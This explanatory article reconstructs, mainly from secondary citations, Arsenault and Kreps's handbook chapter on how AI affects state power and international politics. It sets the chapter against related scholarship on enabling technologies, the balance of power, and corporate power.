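# "AI and International Politics" by Sarah Kreps and Amelia Arsenault

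## The chapter, its authors and the handbook

"AI and International Politics" is a chapter about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects relations among states. Amelia C. Arsenault and Sarah E. Kreps, two political scientists at Cornell University in the United States, wrote it for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), which Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen and five other scholars edited for Oxford University Press. It is chapter 47 of 49, on pages 959 to 980. The chapter belongs to international relations (IR), the study of how states and other actors deal with one another across borders. In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, an essay on how governments and companies use AI to exercise power, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) write that Arsenault and Kreps regard AI as an "enabling force" for states and are sceptical that it will transform politics in unforeseen ways.

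This account was written without access to the chapter's text or abstract, so every claim it attributes to the chapter comes from an essay by Bullock and Swati Srivastava, a political scientist at Purdue University, which cites page 960 twice and page 963 once. Bullock edited the part of the handbook that contains the chapter and so presumably knew it well. But Srivastava and Bullock cite it partly to set their own essay apart from it, so their description calls for some caution. All three citations are to the first five of the chapter's 22 pages, which makes them decent evidence of Arsenault and Kreps's starting point but much weaker evidence of their conclusions.

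### The handbook

The handbook's subject is AI governance, which covers more than law. Dafoe (2022) defines it in the opening chapter, *AI Governance*, as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, together with the policy and research efforts to make that go well. The book has nine sections. After an overview, the early sections cover values such as fairness, privacy and accountability, as well as the design of a regulatory system. The middle sections cover public administration, audits, public opinion and the role of workers, and the later ones cover economics and domestic policy.

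Bullock edited the ninth and last section, "International Politics and AI Governance", which contains seven chapters. Six each cover a specific topic: US-China relations, diplomacy over military AI, the balance of power, the European Union, the global South and NATO. Arsenault and Kreps's chapter has the broadest title of the seven.

The contributors disagree about how much AI will change. Dafoe starts from the premise that AI "will be a transformative technology, with extreme potential risks and benefits", a much bolder position than the one Srivastava and Bullock find in chapter 47. Although the chapter appears in an Oxford reference work, it doesn't represent the settled opinion of the field, or even of the volume. Kevin Macnish, reviewing the handbook for the *Computer Law & Security Review*, called it "a fair starting point" for seeing how different disciplines approach AI governance,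 and recommended it to undergraduates and newcomers.

### Publication dates

When Princeton University's librarians catalogued the online version of Bullock's *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022) from the website as it stood on 10 February 2022, Oxford was posting chapters one at a time, ahead of print, as each passed review. The online handbook carries the date of its first chapter, so that date does not show when chapter 47 appeared. The biographical note under Arsenault's *Review* (2023), a book review published on the website *E-International Relations* on 24 October 2023, mentions a chapter already published in the "forthcoming" handbook. Chapter 47 was therefore probably online by that day, and it could have gone up at any time in the preceding year and a half or more.

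The print dates are firmer. The American trade listing for Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) dates the hardback to April 2024 and prices it at $220. Purdue University's *Virtual Book Launch* (2024) announced an online launch by two Purdue research groups for 22 April. A German bookseller's listing for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024) gives 17 October 2024 for the hardback, though it too dates the e-book to April. The October date is probably a later European release, because a German library catalogue already carried the printed contents pages in September. Oxford's Indian branch published its own edition of Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2025) on 31 October 2025, at 2,450 rupees. It has the same forty-nine chapters, and Oxford does not advertise any revision of them, so the text is probably at least two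 years older than the 2025 date suggests.

It seems likely that Arsenault and Kreps wrote most of the chapter before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI language models to a mass public. The chapter was online within eleven months of that release, and they had to draft it and take it through review first. But they could have added to it late in the process, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the whole text predates ChatGPT.

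Whether the chapter was written before or after ChatGPT's release matters less than one might expect. Kreps was already studying machine-written text before the release, and published an article with Miles McCain and Miles Brundage on AI-generated text as a tool of misinformation in the first 2022 issue of the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. ChatGPT also did not obviously change Arsenault's outlook. In the October 2023 review, almost a year after the release, Arsenault approved of a distinction between "narrow" AI, which learns a specific task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could apply lessons from one kind of problem to an entirely different one. On this view, the systems then in use were narrow and gave no reason to fear that superintelligent machines would soon replace the traditional actors in world politics. Arsenault added that AI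 could not yet act independently of its programmed instructions. A cautious view of AI in the chapter therefore need not date from before ChatGPT, since at least one of its authors still held such a view afterwards.

The order of the authors' names also varies between sources. Oxford's web page puts Kreps first, as does an early contents list, Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, where the chapter is still numbered 9.5. The printed book puts Arsenault first, so Srivastava and Bullock cite "Arsenault and Kreps". The order also differs for chapter 44, with Elsa Kania first on the web page and Justin Key Canfil first in print. The most likely explanation is that Oxford never updated its web list after the authors settled on their final order. "Arsenault and Kreps" is the form to use in a citation.

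### The authors

Kreps is the senior of the two. She is the John L. Wetherill Professor in Cornell's Department of Government and directs the university's Tech Policy Institute, according to eCornell's *Sarah Kreps*. Before her academic career, she was a US Air Force officer from 1999 to 2003, whose work included procuring advanced surveillance technology. She joined Cornell in 2008.

Kreps is a nonresident fellow at Brookings, a Washington think tank. Her early research was more about war than technology. *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011) examines the alliances the United States formed for its military interventions after the Cold War. Two books on drones followed, one of them written with the philosopher John Kaag. In *Taxing Wars* (2018), she argued that American governments have come to pay for wars by borrowing instead of taxing, so citizens feel less of the cost and scrutinise the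 wars less. In *Social Media and International Relations* (2020), she argued that social media help authoritarian governments stay in power at home and meddle in political debate inside democracies. Srivastava and Bullock report a similar argument in the chapter. In both cases, companies build a technology for commercial reasons and existing governments use it for their own ends.

Kreps has since moved further into AI and the industries behind it. In 2024 she began co-leading a project, supported by the US Department of Defense, on threats to the supply of semiconductors. She is also a co-author of the thirteenth edition of the textbook *International Relations*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction of her in its *Global Affairs Expert Webinar AI and Geopolitics*. In September 2025 she contributed a paper subtitled "How Accelerating AGI Development Could Enhance Strategic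 Stability" to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. Strategic stability means, roughly, that rival powers have little reason to attack first.

Arsenault is a doctoral candidate in international relations at Cornell and a graduate fellow at the institute that Kreps directs. She studies how AI, surveillance tools and "smart city" systems (networks of sensors and software that help run a city) shape international politics. She holds a 2026–27 predoctoral fellowship at the Henry A. Kissinger Center for Global Affairs at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies, according to the America in the World Consortium's *Amelia C. Arsenault*. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council and its Department of National Defence have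 funded her work.

Kreps and Arsenault also wrote *Cyber scares and prophylactic policies* (2024) with Keren Snider and Daphna Canetti. The article, published in the *Journal of Peace Research*, uses evidence from more than one country to examine whether cyberattacks make the public more willing to accept surveillance, as conventional terrorism does.

### Terms from international relations

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Many international relations scholars think that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others tend to combine against it, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia eventually did against Napoleon's France. Some weaker states instead join the threatening power and hope for good terms, which scholars call bandwagoning. The balance of power is central to realism, the view that world politics is a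 contest for power and security among states with no higher authority to protect them.

To judge how AI shifts the balance of power, one needs to measure how much AI power each state has, which is hard. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, which Arsenault reviewed in 2023, Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala estimate an "AI balance of power" from each state's innovation score, its number of AI patents and its technology exports relative to rivals. Arsenault accepted the intuition, since a strong domestic industry helps a state acquire new technology, but objected to the counting. Analysts can count tanks because tanks are visible and roughly comparable, but algorithms are neither, and two AI patents may differ enormously in what they allow a state to do. This objection seems right, and the problem extends beyond patents, since governments that cannot see one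 another's AI capabilities well may misjudge the balance of power and react to it wrongly.

International order means the rules, institutions and habits that regulate dealings among states. The most basic of those rules is sovereignty, each state's claim to final authority over its own territory. The largest technology companies are richer than most states, as Srivastava and Bullock observe, but because they are not sovereign, they cannot join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty.

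A change in the balance of power need not change the order. China could overtake the United States in AI while both kept the same treaties and seats at the United Nations. AI can also change the order without changing the ranking of states, by altering the habits and rules by which governments deal with their citizens or with one another. Arsenault had something like this in mind when she faulted Ndzendze and Marwala for linking AI to the decline of democracy without explaining the mechanism. She pointed to research on repression, surveillance, inequality and disinformation, and suggested that differences between democratic and authoritarian uses of AI could move the world towards or away from "digital authoritarianism".

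Scholars call an analysis state-centric when it treats governments as the main actors and gives companies and other groups a minor part. Realists usually reason this way, and it is a sensible simplification for much of the history of war and diplomacy. It fits AI less well, because private companies build the most advanced systems. Arsenault wrote in her review that IR scholars may also have to reconsider what counts as an "actor" as weapons and other systems make more decisions on their own, though she did not argue that AI had already reached that point.

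The remaining two terms describe kinds of technology. An enabling technology improves many existing tools and activities, rather than being a single new weapon or product with one job, such as a ballistic missile. The idea entered the debate on AI and world politics largely through *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued there that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a specific weapon. The engine has no military use on its own, but armies put it into trucks, tanks and aircraft, and it changed how they moved, supplied themselves and fought.

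A general-purpose technology spreads through the whole economy and changes many sectors over decades. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners first used electric motors to replace the central steam engine, and the large gains in output came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Srivastava and Bullock apply both this term and "enabling technology" to AI. The two overlap a good deal, but "enabling" emphasizes what a technology does for existing tools, rather than how widely it spreads and how long that takes.

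Whether AI is understood in these terms or as a weapon affects what one should expect from competition among states. A government that buys missiles gets most of the benefit on delivery, though it still has to train crews and maintain the missiles. To gain from an enabling technology, a government needs skilled people, data and computing resources, and must reorganise its armed forces, agencies and industries to use them. Two states with equally good AI could therefore end up with very different amounts of power. An enabling technology is also harder for any one government to keep to itself, since much of the necessary data, hardware and talent comes from networks that cross borders.

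## What the chapter claims about AI and state power

### AI as an enabling force

Srivastava and Bullock find two views on the chapter's second page, that AI is an enabling force for states and that it is unlikely to transform politics in unforeseen ways. The first view supports the second, because if AI mostly improves what governments already do, such as gathering intelligence or preparing for talks, an analyst can anticipate much of its effect by looking at what governments do now.

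Srivastava and Bullock cite Horowitz's 2018 article for the same phrase, "enabling force", so it could come from either text. The idea very likely came from Horowitz, who also co-wrote the handbook's chapter on the balance of power. Horowitz called AI "the ultimate enabler" and cited Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, for the comparison with electricity.

Horowitz was partly objecting to how people talked about AI. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and people in the American defence community sometimes discussed AI as though it were a munition. Horowitz pointed instead to its many uses. It can steer tanks, ships or drones with little human supervision. It can also sort information. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses the kind of image recognition that tags holiday photographs to pick out objects in drone footage.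 AI could also help commanders run a battle by turning large amounts of data into forecasts.

Civilian agencies have found a similar range of uses for AI. Srivastava and Bullock cite Government Accountability Office figures showing that US federal agencies reported about 1,200 uses in 2022. The figures are decent evidence that AI has a wide range of uses, but poor evidence that it has increased state power, because the agencies counted problems that AI might solve, whether or not it had solved any.

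### Who gains from an enabling technology

Horowitz's best example of why adoption matters is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain was the best in the world at using battleships, and its admirals at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies instead used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. Britain lost its early advantage because its navy was built around battleships.

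Horowitz explains such cases with his adoption capacity theory. It predicts how fast a military innovation spreads, and how it affects the balance of power, from the financial and organisational demands of adopting it. The financial demands depend on the price of the hardware and on whether armed forces can buy the underlying technology commercially or must develop it themselves. The organisational demands are high if the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its main task, or if it threatens people with high standing, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

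Financial and organisational obstacles can favour different states. Where the main obstacle is money, AI helps countries that are already rich and strong, as Horowitz expected of image recognition. Where it is organisational, the leading military may do worst, because officers who believe they are already ahead are hard to persuade to change. For instance, swarms of uncrewed vehicles might make large ships and aircraft look costly and obsolete, and the countries that own the most of them would have the most to rethink. So even if AI does enable states, it could either entrench or upset their current ranking.

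The result also depends on how quickly AI spreads. Horowitz argued that if private companies keep leading and military algorithms closely resemble commercial ones, armed forces around the world will acquire them quickly and early movers will not stay ahead for long. That would narrow military gaps between countries, including the one between the United States and China. But the leaders would pull further ahead if the most important military uses came from defence research, which rivals find harder to copy, or if only the wealthiest countries and companies could pay for the computing power behind the best algorithms. A strong military that failed to adapt would then lose more. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leaned towards quick spread, expecting AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

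Horowitz acknowledged that he was applying lessons from older technologies to one that armed forces had barely begun to use. In 2018 no military had used AI to achieve what he called a military innovation, meaning a significant change in how it fights. He also considered only narrow AI, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, partly because experts disagreed about whether general systems were a few decades or centuries away. That restriction is now a weakness, since a single commercial model can write software, translate documents and analyse images. His argument about adoption still mostly holds, because a ministry that cannot reorganise its work around a narrow system will presumably struggle with a general one too, at least while people still have to do the reorganising. If AI systems could do much of the reorganising themselves, organisational capacity would matter less, and the comparison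 with electricity would be considerably weaker.

A second problem is that the enabling thesis is compatible with almost any outcome. If the United States pulls ahead, one can say it had more to build on, and if a smaller state catches up, one can say it adopted the technology better. Testing the thesis would require measuring each state's capacity to adopt AI before seeing the results, perhaps by recording how long its agencies take to put a new system into regular use.

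### Power among states, alliances and international order

On power among states, Srivastava and Bullock credit the chapter with the enabling claim and the scepticism, but not with a ranking of states or a forecast of who will lead. They also write that states are racing to secure AI before their rivals do, and that global networks of data, computing and talent make zero-sum competition difficult. They cite other contributors to the handbook for those two points, rather than Arsenault and Kreps.

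They report nothing that the chapter says about alliances. Kreps's 2011 book on American coalitions is no substitute, since it isn't about AI.

The evidence on international order is only slightly better. The scepticism on page 960 is relevant but ambiguous. Arsenault and Kreps may think that AI will not change world politics very much, or that its effects will be large but of kinds scholars can already see, such as sharper competition and better surveillance. The second reading leaves room for a large shift in how states deal with one another.

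Calling AI an enabling technology does not settle which reading is right, since electricity and the combustion engine were enabling technologies that changed the world enormously. Srivastava and Bullock use Horowitz's comparison with electricity to stress how transformative AI could be. Arsenault and Kreps would need a further argument to show that AI, as an enabling technology, is not very transformative, for example that governments adopt new technology slowly or that rivals copy one another's gains. Whether they make one is unknown. E-International Relations' *Author profile* of Arsenault describes the chapter only as exploring "AI's impact on international politics".

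### The trade negotiation example

The only concrete example known from the chapter, on page 963, is an AI system from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a worldwide business organisation, that gives advice on negotiating trade agreements. This is almost certainly the Cognitive Trade Advisor, which ICC's Brazilian branch built with IBM and presented at the World Trade Organization's headquarters in October 2018. However, Srivastava and Bullock say the system also advises on contracts, which ICC's announcements don't mention.

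Trade agreements have become very long. *Trade negotiations next frontier artificial intelligence*, an article from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, compares two American deals. The 1985 agreement with Israel has fewer than 8,000 words, mostly on tariffs and similar matters. The 2004 agreement with Singapore has about 70,000, mostly on other subjects, including labour rights, e-commerce and intellectual property. A government with only a few trade officials may struggle even to read what its counterparts have signed.

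The prototype dealt with one technical part of these agreements, the rules of origin, which determine which country a product comes from. They matter because a lower tariff usually applies only to goods that count as the partner's own. If a Brazilian factory assembles a machine largely from Chinese parts, the rules determine whether Canada must treat the machine as Brazilian.

ICC (2018) says that it and IBM gave the system trade agreements that Canada and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, had each signed with other partners. The announcement gives their length as "700 hundred pages", presumably a slip for 700. IBM's Watson software picked out the provisions on origin and grouped similar ones. A negotiator could then look up which standard an agreement applied to a given industry, or compare a country's past agreements to see what strategy it tended to follow. An assistant called "Adam"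 answered questions in ordinary language, such as which rule of origin applied to a certain product. ICC also says the system could process thousands of provisions in less than a second.

Srivastava and Bullock describe the users as ICC's members, "typically lobbyists", and treat the system as an example of corporate power, but ICC's announcement presents it as a tool for trade negotiators and delegates, who represent governments. The mistake could be Srivastava and Bullock's or could come from the chapter. The difference matters for the chapter's argument because a tool that helps diplomats prepare for talks is a much better example of AI enabling states than one that helps lobbyists.

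It is less clear which governments could use it. At the launch, Ana Lizano, a Costa Rican diplomat at the WTO, suggested making such tools available to the organisation's wider membership, according to Digital Watch's *Shaping an intelligent tech and trade initiative* (2018). Gabriel Petrus, who led the development for ICC Brazil, spoke of public and open-source tools. But audience members still asked who owned the data and whether the source code was public, and ICC has answered neither question in its announcements.

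Bargaining power in trade talks comes mostly from the size of the market that a country can open or close, and from how well it could manage without a deal. Software that reads treaties changes neither, but the information it finds can help. A negotiator who knows that the other side accepted a looser rule in an earlier agreement can ask for the same again. Governments generally publish their trade agreements, so a large trade ministry can already find this out by paying lawyers to read them. A small ministry often can't afford to, so the same saving in labour is worth more to it.

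Several speakers at the launch made roughly this case. One said the system could be a big help to developing countries with small negotiating teams. Bonapas Onguglo of UNCTAD added that AI could preserve the memory of past talks in governments whose negotiators change often. But Julia Seiermann, an economist at UNCTAD, warned that technology could also worsen existing inequalities, and thought the key was to give everyone access to both the tool and the data. She seems right. If every delegation has the same system, the weakest probably gain the most, but a rich government could build a better one and train it on confidential records of its own negotiations.

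There is little evidence that the system improved anyone's negotiating. UNCTAD pointed to a test in which another company's software looked for risks in five non-disclosure agreements. The software was 94% accurate and took 26 seconds, while 20 lawyers averaged 85% and 92 minutes. The test shows that software could read legal text quickly and accurately in 2018, but non-disclosure agreements are short and fairly standard, and spotting a risk is very different from winning a concession. Sandra Rios, another speaker at the launch, cautioned that the system would not itself provide results.

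There is also little sign that the software has been used in real talks. When the ICC gave the project an award the following year, Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, said only that it "could provide invaluable support to negotiators" (ICC, 2019). Canada and Mercosur, whose negotiations inspired the prototype, stopped talking in 2021 and agreed to restart only in 2025 (Gardiner Roberts, *Canada and Mercosur resume negotiations on a free trade agreement*). By the end of April 2026 three chapters were nearly complete and the two sides hoped to sign late in the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mercosur-Canada Trade Deal Closes Three Chapters in Latest Round* (2026). The delay suggests that something other than slow reading held up the agreement, but it doesn't show that the software failed, since it may never have played any part.

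So the system probably saved labour and, if small delegations could get it, gave them somewhat more information. This is roughly what the enabling thesis would predict, with the same governments negotiating the same kind of agreement but better prepared. Newer tools could affect bargaining more directly, because they offer advice on the concessions themselves. Guru, a commentator for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes one that scores how acceptable each element of a peace agreement would be to Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the European Union, as well as AI agents that recommend what to say during talks.

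### Arsenault's review and essay of 2023

Arsenault published two short pieces on related questions in 2023, without Kreps as a co-author. They show what Arsenault expects from an account of AI and state power, though neither summarizes the chapter.

In the October review of Ndzendze and Marwala's book, Arsenault accepted that competition over AI seems to support the realist claim that states seek relative gains, meaning that they want to do better than their rivals and not just do well. But she faulted Ndzendze and Marwala for not asking whether non-human agency might eventually matter. That question about what counts as an actor is awkward for realists. Classical realists trace conflict to human nature, and structural realists treat unified states as nearly the only actors that matter. Neither assumption fits easily with weapons that select their own targets.

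This goes beyond the enabling thesis, which assumes that someone is using the technology. If software starts to make military or diplomatic decisions, we have to ask both how well a state uses AI and how far its leaders are still making the decisions.

Arsenault also wanted more attention to who gains from AI and who loses. Dependency theorists argue that rich countries keep poor ones subordinate in the world economy. She thought the chapter on their ideas should have discussed the insecure workers who help train AI systems and the near-monopoly of American technology firms. She wanted the passages on trade to examine how talk of efficiency makes data-driven policies look rational and objective. The same criticism would apply to the Cognitive Trade Advisor, whose promoters promised better deals and "win-win solutions" without addressing whose interests the deals would serve.

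Arsenault's February essay, *Democracy and Our Digital Future in the Age of AI*, concerns a state's power over its own citizens. Most of its examples of AI misuse come from democracies, chiefly the United States, though it begins with the common view that authoritarian governments are the most likely to abuse AI. China uses facial recognition and predictive software against the Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, and exports surveillance technology that other authoritarian governments could use in the same way.

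In predictive policing, the most instructive of these cases, police forces in the United States and Britain have used software that finds patterns in old crime records to predict which places or people are likely to be involved in crime. The records reflect years of heavier policing in Black, Brown and poor communities, so the software tends to send officers back there. AI enables the police here in the sense Horowitz meant, and it also strengthens their prejudices.

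Democratic oversight did not reliably catch such projects. The New Orleans police used software from the data company Palantir for six years under a secret arrangement, and New York's police spent millions of dollars on facial recognition and other AI tools without the public's knowledge. These cases show that elections and courts are not enough to keep a government's use of AI within democratic limits, though a few American examples can't establish how common such secrecy is in democracies. Arsenault did not claim that democracies are as bad as China.

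Arsenault nevertheless rejected "techno-determinism", the belief that technology settles political outcomes whatever people decide. She wanted governments to bar algorithms from some matters and open the remaining systems to scrutiny. Horowitz likewise held that a technology's effects depend more on how organisations choose to use it than on the technology itself. In one sentence of the essay, Arsenault also urged democracies to work with allies that share their vision of digital governance, but she did not say whether AI makes alliances stronger or weaker.

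## How other scholars answer the same question and use the chapter

As far as the known citations show, Arsenault and Kreps think states gain power from AI because it improves what governments already do. Most other scholars would accept that it does this, but they disagree about which states gain most, whether one state's gain must be another's loss, and whether companies also gain power.

### Which states gain

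Horowitz, Pindyck and Mahoney, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the balance of power, seem to give the answer closest to Arsenault and Kreps's. Srivastava and Bullock cite Arsenault and Kreps on the race among states to secure AI and on how governments could use AI to write propaganda tailored to individual readers. In both cases, governments gain by using AI sooner or better than other governments.

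The full title of their chapter is "AI, the International Balance of Power, and National Security Strategy". AI can affect a single state's power quite differently from how it affects the international system. Suppose the American and Chinese air forces both use AI to plan missions twice as fast. Each becomes stronger, but neither gains on the other, so the balance of power doesn't change. The system may still become more dangerous, because both governments have less time to think in a crisis. The enabling claim is about what AI does for a single state. To apply it to the balance of power, one also has to know who adopts AI faster or better.

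Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, dispute Horowitz's 2018 argument that commercial AI might well let weaker states catch up. Jeffrey Ding is now a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe also wrote the handbook's opening chapter. They take their definition of a general-purpose technology from economics. Such a technology spreads widely, keeps improving for a long time, and brings its main benefits only after other technologies have changed around it. Aircraft engines don't qualify because they have too few uses. Ding and Dafoe point out that people can speak of the electrification or computerisation of an army but have no equivalent word for aircraft engines.

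Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces broadly but slowly. Part of the effect is indirect, since a more productive economy can make more weapons. States with a strong civilian industry in the technology gain most, because their armed forces can draw on its engineers, suppliers and infrastructure.

Ding and Dafoe draw their evidence from electricity. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but armies and navies took many decades to adopt wireless telegraphy, searchlights, electric fire control and many other electrical technologies. Russia's forces adopted one such innovation early, pioneering electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and Ding and Dafoe argue that this weak base kept its military from taking full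 advantage of electrification.

To check whether Russia lagged simply because it was poor or badly organised, Ding and Dafoe also compare how the two countries adopted submarines, which they treat as a narrower technology. If Russia kept up in submarines but not in electrification, poverty and bad organisation don't explain the lag well. The check is sensible, but the two technologies overlap, since Ding and Dafoe also list submarine propulsion among the military uses of electricity.

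One comparison between two countries can't settle the disagreement, and both sides may be partly right. A small state can probably buy good image recognition for its drones while its armed forces as a whole still fall behind. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because much of it is software that runs on networks and computers people already own. But if Ding and Dafoe are roughly right, AI helps some states far more than others, and a government can't close the gap just by buying AI systems.

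Ding has since developed the argument about general-purpose technologies in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to The Wire China's *Jeffrey Ding on the Spread of AI* (2024), he thinks that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race, and that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

In *AI IR*, a forum of short essays in *International Studies Review*, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) also expect the strong to gain most. In the forum's introduction, *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari write that military AI will largely benefit those who already dominate the international system and the world economy. Smaller states would then face more pressure to side with the United States or China.

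### Shared supply chains and zero-sum rivalry

Ding's handbook chapter, "Dueling Perspectives in AI and U.S.-China Relations", contrasts technonationalism with technoglobalism. Technonationalists take the nation-state as the key unit for understanding technology, and so tend to see an arms race or a new Cold War. Technoglobalists stress that technology develops through cross-border networks. Srivastava and Bullock rely on Ding when they write that such networks make zero-sum competition difficult. In a talk on the same theme, *Bringing Techno-Globalism Back*, Ding defended a moderate technoglobalism that does not include the claim that geography has stopped mattering, which the talk's announcement calls "an easy target".

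If Ding is right, rivals can often gain together. Srivastava and Bullock use an example from Ding's chapter, AI translation, which could let officials from rival states talk in real time. The AI trade adviser in Arsenault and Kreps's chapter could help a negotiator win extra concessions, but these would come partly at the other side's expense. Both tools enable states, so we can't tell from the word "enabling" whether AI makes relations between them more or less competitive.

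A state can also use shared networks as a weapon, which is a difficulty for Ding's position. Drawing on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, Srivastava and Bullock note that the United States can exploit China's dependence on foreign semiconductors by restricting exports. This works best when there are few suppliers. Taiwan makes the overwhelming majority of the advanced chips AI relies on, as Baele and Bukhari point out, but data, ideas and skilled people come from many places. Srivastava and Bullock observed in 2024 that Chinese AI was advancing despite the American restrictions, in particular because Chinese developers shared their models openly and built on one another's work. Ding's point therefore looks stronger for data and talent than for compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models.

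Ding's own work also seems to contain a tension, since he doubts that the nation is the right unit of analysis, yet his book explains the rise and fall of nations. The positions are compatible if the ingredients of AI cross borders easily but the ability to use them doesn't. Ding and Dafoe note that computers raised productivity more in the United States than in its industrial rivals, and they partly credit American universities, which adapted better to the demand for new skills. A government that accepts this argument should worry more about training its own engineers and less about shutting other countries out.

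### Companies as well as states

As an alternative to both handbook chapters, Srivastava and Bullock argue that AI gives power to companies as well as governments. They divide this power into three kinds, following a tradition that goes back to the political theorist Steven Lukes. Instrumental power is direct, observable influence, such as lobbying. Structural power comes from an actor's position, such as a market share so large that everyone else has to adapt to it. Discursive power shapes what people want and what they regard as normal.

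Governments gain instrumental power from autonomous weapons, structural power from surveillance that makes a population easier to govern, and discursive power from tailored propaganda. Companies gain instrumental power by monitoring their employees. Their structural power grows because the best models need huge amounts of data, computing power and talent, which the largest firms can most easily afford. They gain discursive power when customers accept new habits, such as trading personal data for a service.

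Amazon's Ring doorbell is probably their most useful example. Its facial recognition feature picks out "strangers", which may make a neighbourhood seem more threatening and constant filming seem normal. The cameras also feed into police systems. Amazon and the police both gain without defeating a rival, and an account limited to competition between states would leave this out.

The taxonomy helps identify where AI might matter, but it is much less useful for comparing those areas. It doesn't show whether AI adds more to the power of companies or of governments, or how much it adds to either. Srivastava and Bullock admit that corporate influence on people's identities and preferences is hard to capture. A list of possible gains is also hard to disprove, unlike a forecast that the gap between the United States and China will narrow.

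They also expect governments and technology companies to cooperate and clash at the same time. The European Union, for example, regulates American technology companies while working with them to build its "sovereign cloud". They reject the idea of a "technopolar" order in which such companies replace states. On their view, a company can help a government perform its functions without acquiring a state's legal standing.

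Srivastava and Bullock call the overview by Horowitz, Pindyck and Mahoney "largely state-centric", but they don't say this about Arsenault and Kreps's chapter. They take the trade adviser from it as an example of corporate power, so Arsenault and Kreps must have looked beyond governments at least once.

### Whether Arsenault and Kreps are too sceptical

Srivastava and Bullock criticize Arsenault and Kreps for being "skeptical of AI's unforeseen transformative potential". They say their own taxonomy goes further because it includes private actors and potential AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human direction.

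If Arsenault and Kreps set out only to describe effects that were already visible, the complaint mostly fails, because a description of the present doesn't have to include predictions. Nor can anyone describe an effect that is truly unforeseen. Srivastava and Bullock don't describe one either, since autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and propaganda were all familiar worries by 2024. Their discussion of AI agents is more speculative, but its firmest example is automated share trading, which is believed to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index briefly fell by 1,000 points. They also wrote, correctly for 2024, that AI agents could not yet do most tasks that matter to markets.

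However, I found no evidence that the chapter is so modest. Doubting that AI will transform politics is also a forecast, and if Kreps and Arsenault make it, they need to explain why increasingly autonomous systems wouldn't transform politics. Arsenault, at least, took this problem seriously in her 2023 review.

Ding and Dafoe's history of electricity suggests a better objection, which applies even to a purely descriptive chapter. Someone who surveyed the world's navies in 1890 would have found some useful electrical equipment, and could reasonably have concluded that electricity made ships a little better at what they already did. That conclusion would have been fair at the time but a very poor guide to the navies of 1945. If AI follows a similar course, a list of its visible effects will understate the eventual change, especially early on.

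The International Studies Review forum gives the sceptics more support. Baele and Bukhari open with a survey of 480 AI researchers, 73% of whom agreed that automation was likely to bring change at least on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But they tentatively conclude that in international politics, AI seems to deepen existing gaps, rivalries and tendencies "rather than shaking down the existing system".

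One of their examples is the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The participating states adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, but they decide by consensus and have since failed to agree on anything stronger. Many developing countries want a binding treaty, but Baele and Bukhari think the great powers with a technological edge largely determine the outcome, or lack of one, as they have in other negotiations. Eugenio Garcia, the Brazilian diplomat who wrote the forum's conclusion, warns that Western companies' use of poor countries' data and cheap labour resembles colonialism, and that armed forces will probably try out AI weapons in those countries first.

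But deepening an existing tendency can change a great deal. Baele and Bukhari themselves suggest that AI may speed the shift from an American-led order to one with two poles, which would be among the biggest changes in world politics since the Cold War.

Some of the forum's caution is also out of date. Kenneth Payne, another contributor, asked the language model GPT-3 about the future of naval warfare. Its first answer favoured submarines, but when he asked again, its answer didn't choose between submarines and surface ships. Payne concluded that such models were unreliable, though useful for suggesting options to human strategists. Today's models are much better, so GPT-3's answers are now weak evidence for doubting them. The argument about who benefits doesn't depend on models being weak, and it may even be stronger now if only a few countries and companies can afford to build the best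 ones.

Three other contributors, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen, criticize much writing on AI and war for telling "bigger, faster, smarter, better" stories when the extent of any change will depend mainly on social and institutional factors. Their criticism could apply to the enabling thesis, because the claim that AI improves what governments do is the same kind of story unless it comes with an explanation of how ministries and armies would have to change.

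### The chapter's place in the field

*AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 literature review by Ingvild Bode, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, helps place the chapter in the field. Bode finds four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most scholars who write about the balance of power add AI to existing concepts. Many treat technology as a neutral tool that states use for their own ends, while others assume that it follows its own course and that states can only adapt. Another group, mostly scholars of military innovation, doubts that AI is as revolutionary as others claim.

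Bode doesn't cite Arsenault and Kreps, but their chapter probably belongs under the balance of power, near scholars who see AI as a tool and those who doubt that it is revolutionary. Kreps's separate research on machine-written misinformation fits under disinformation.

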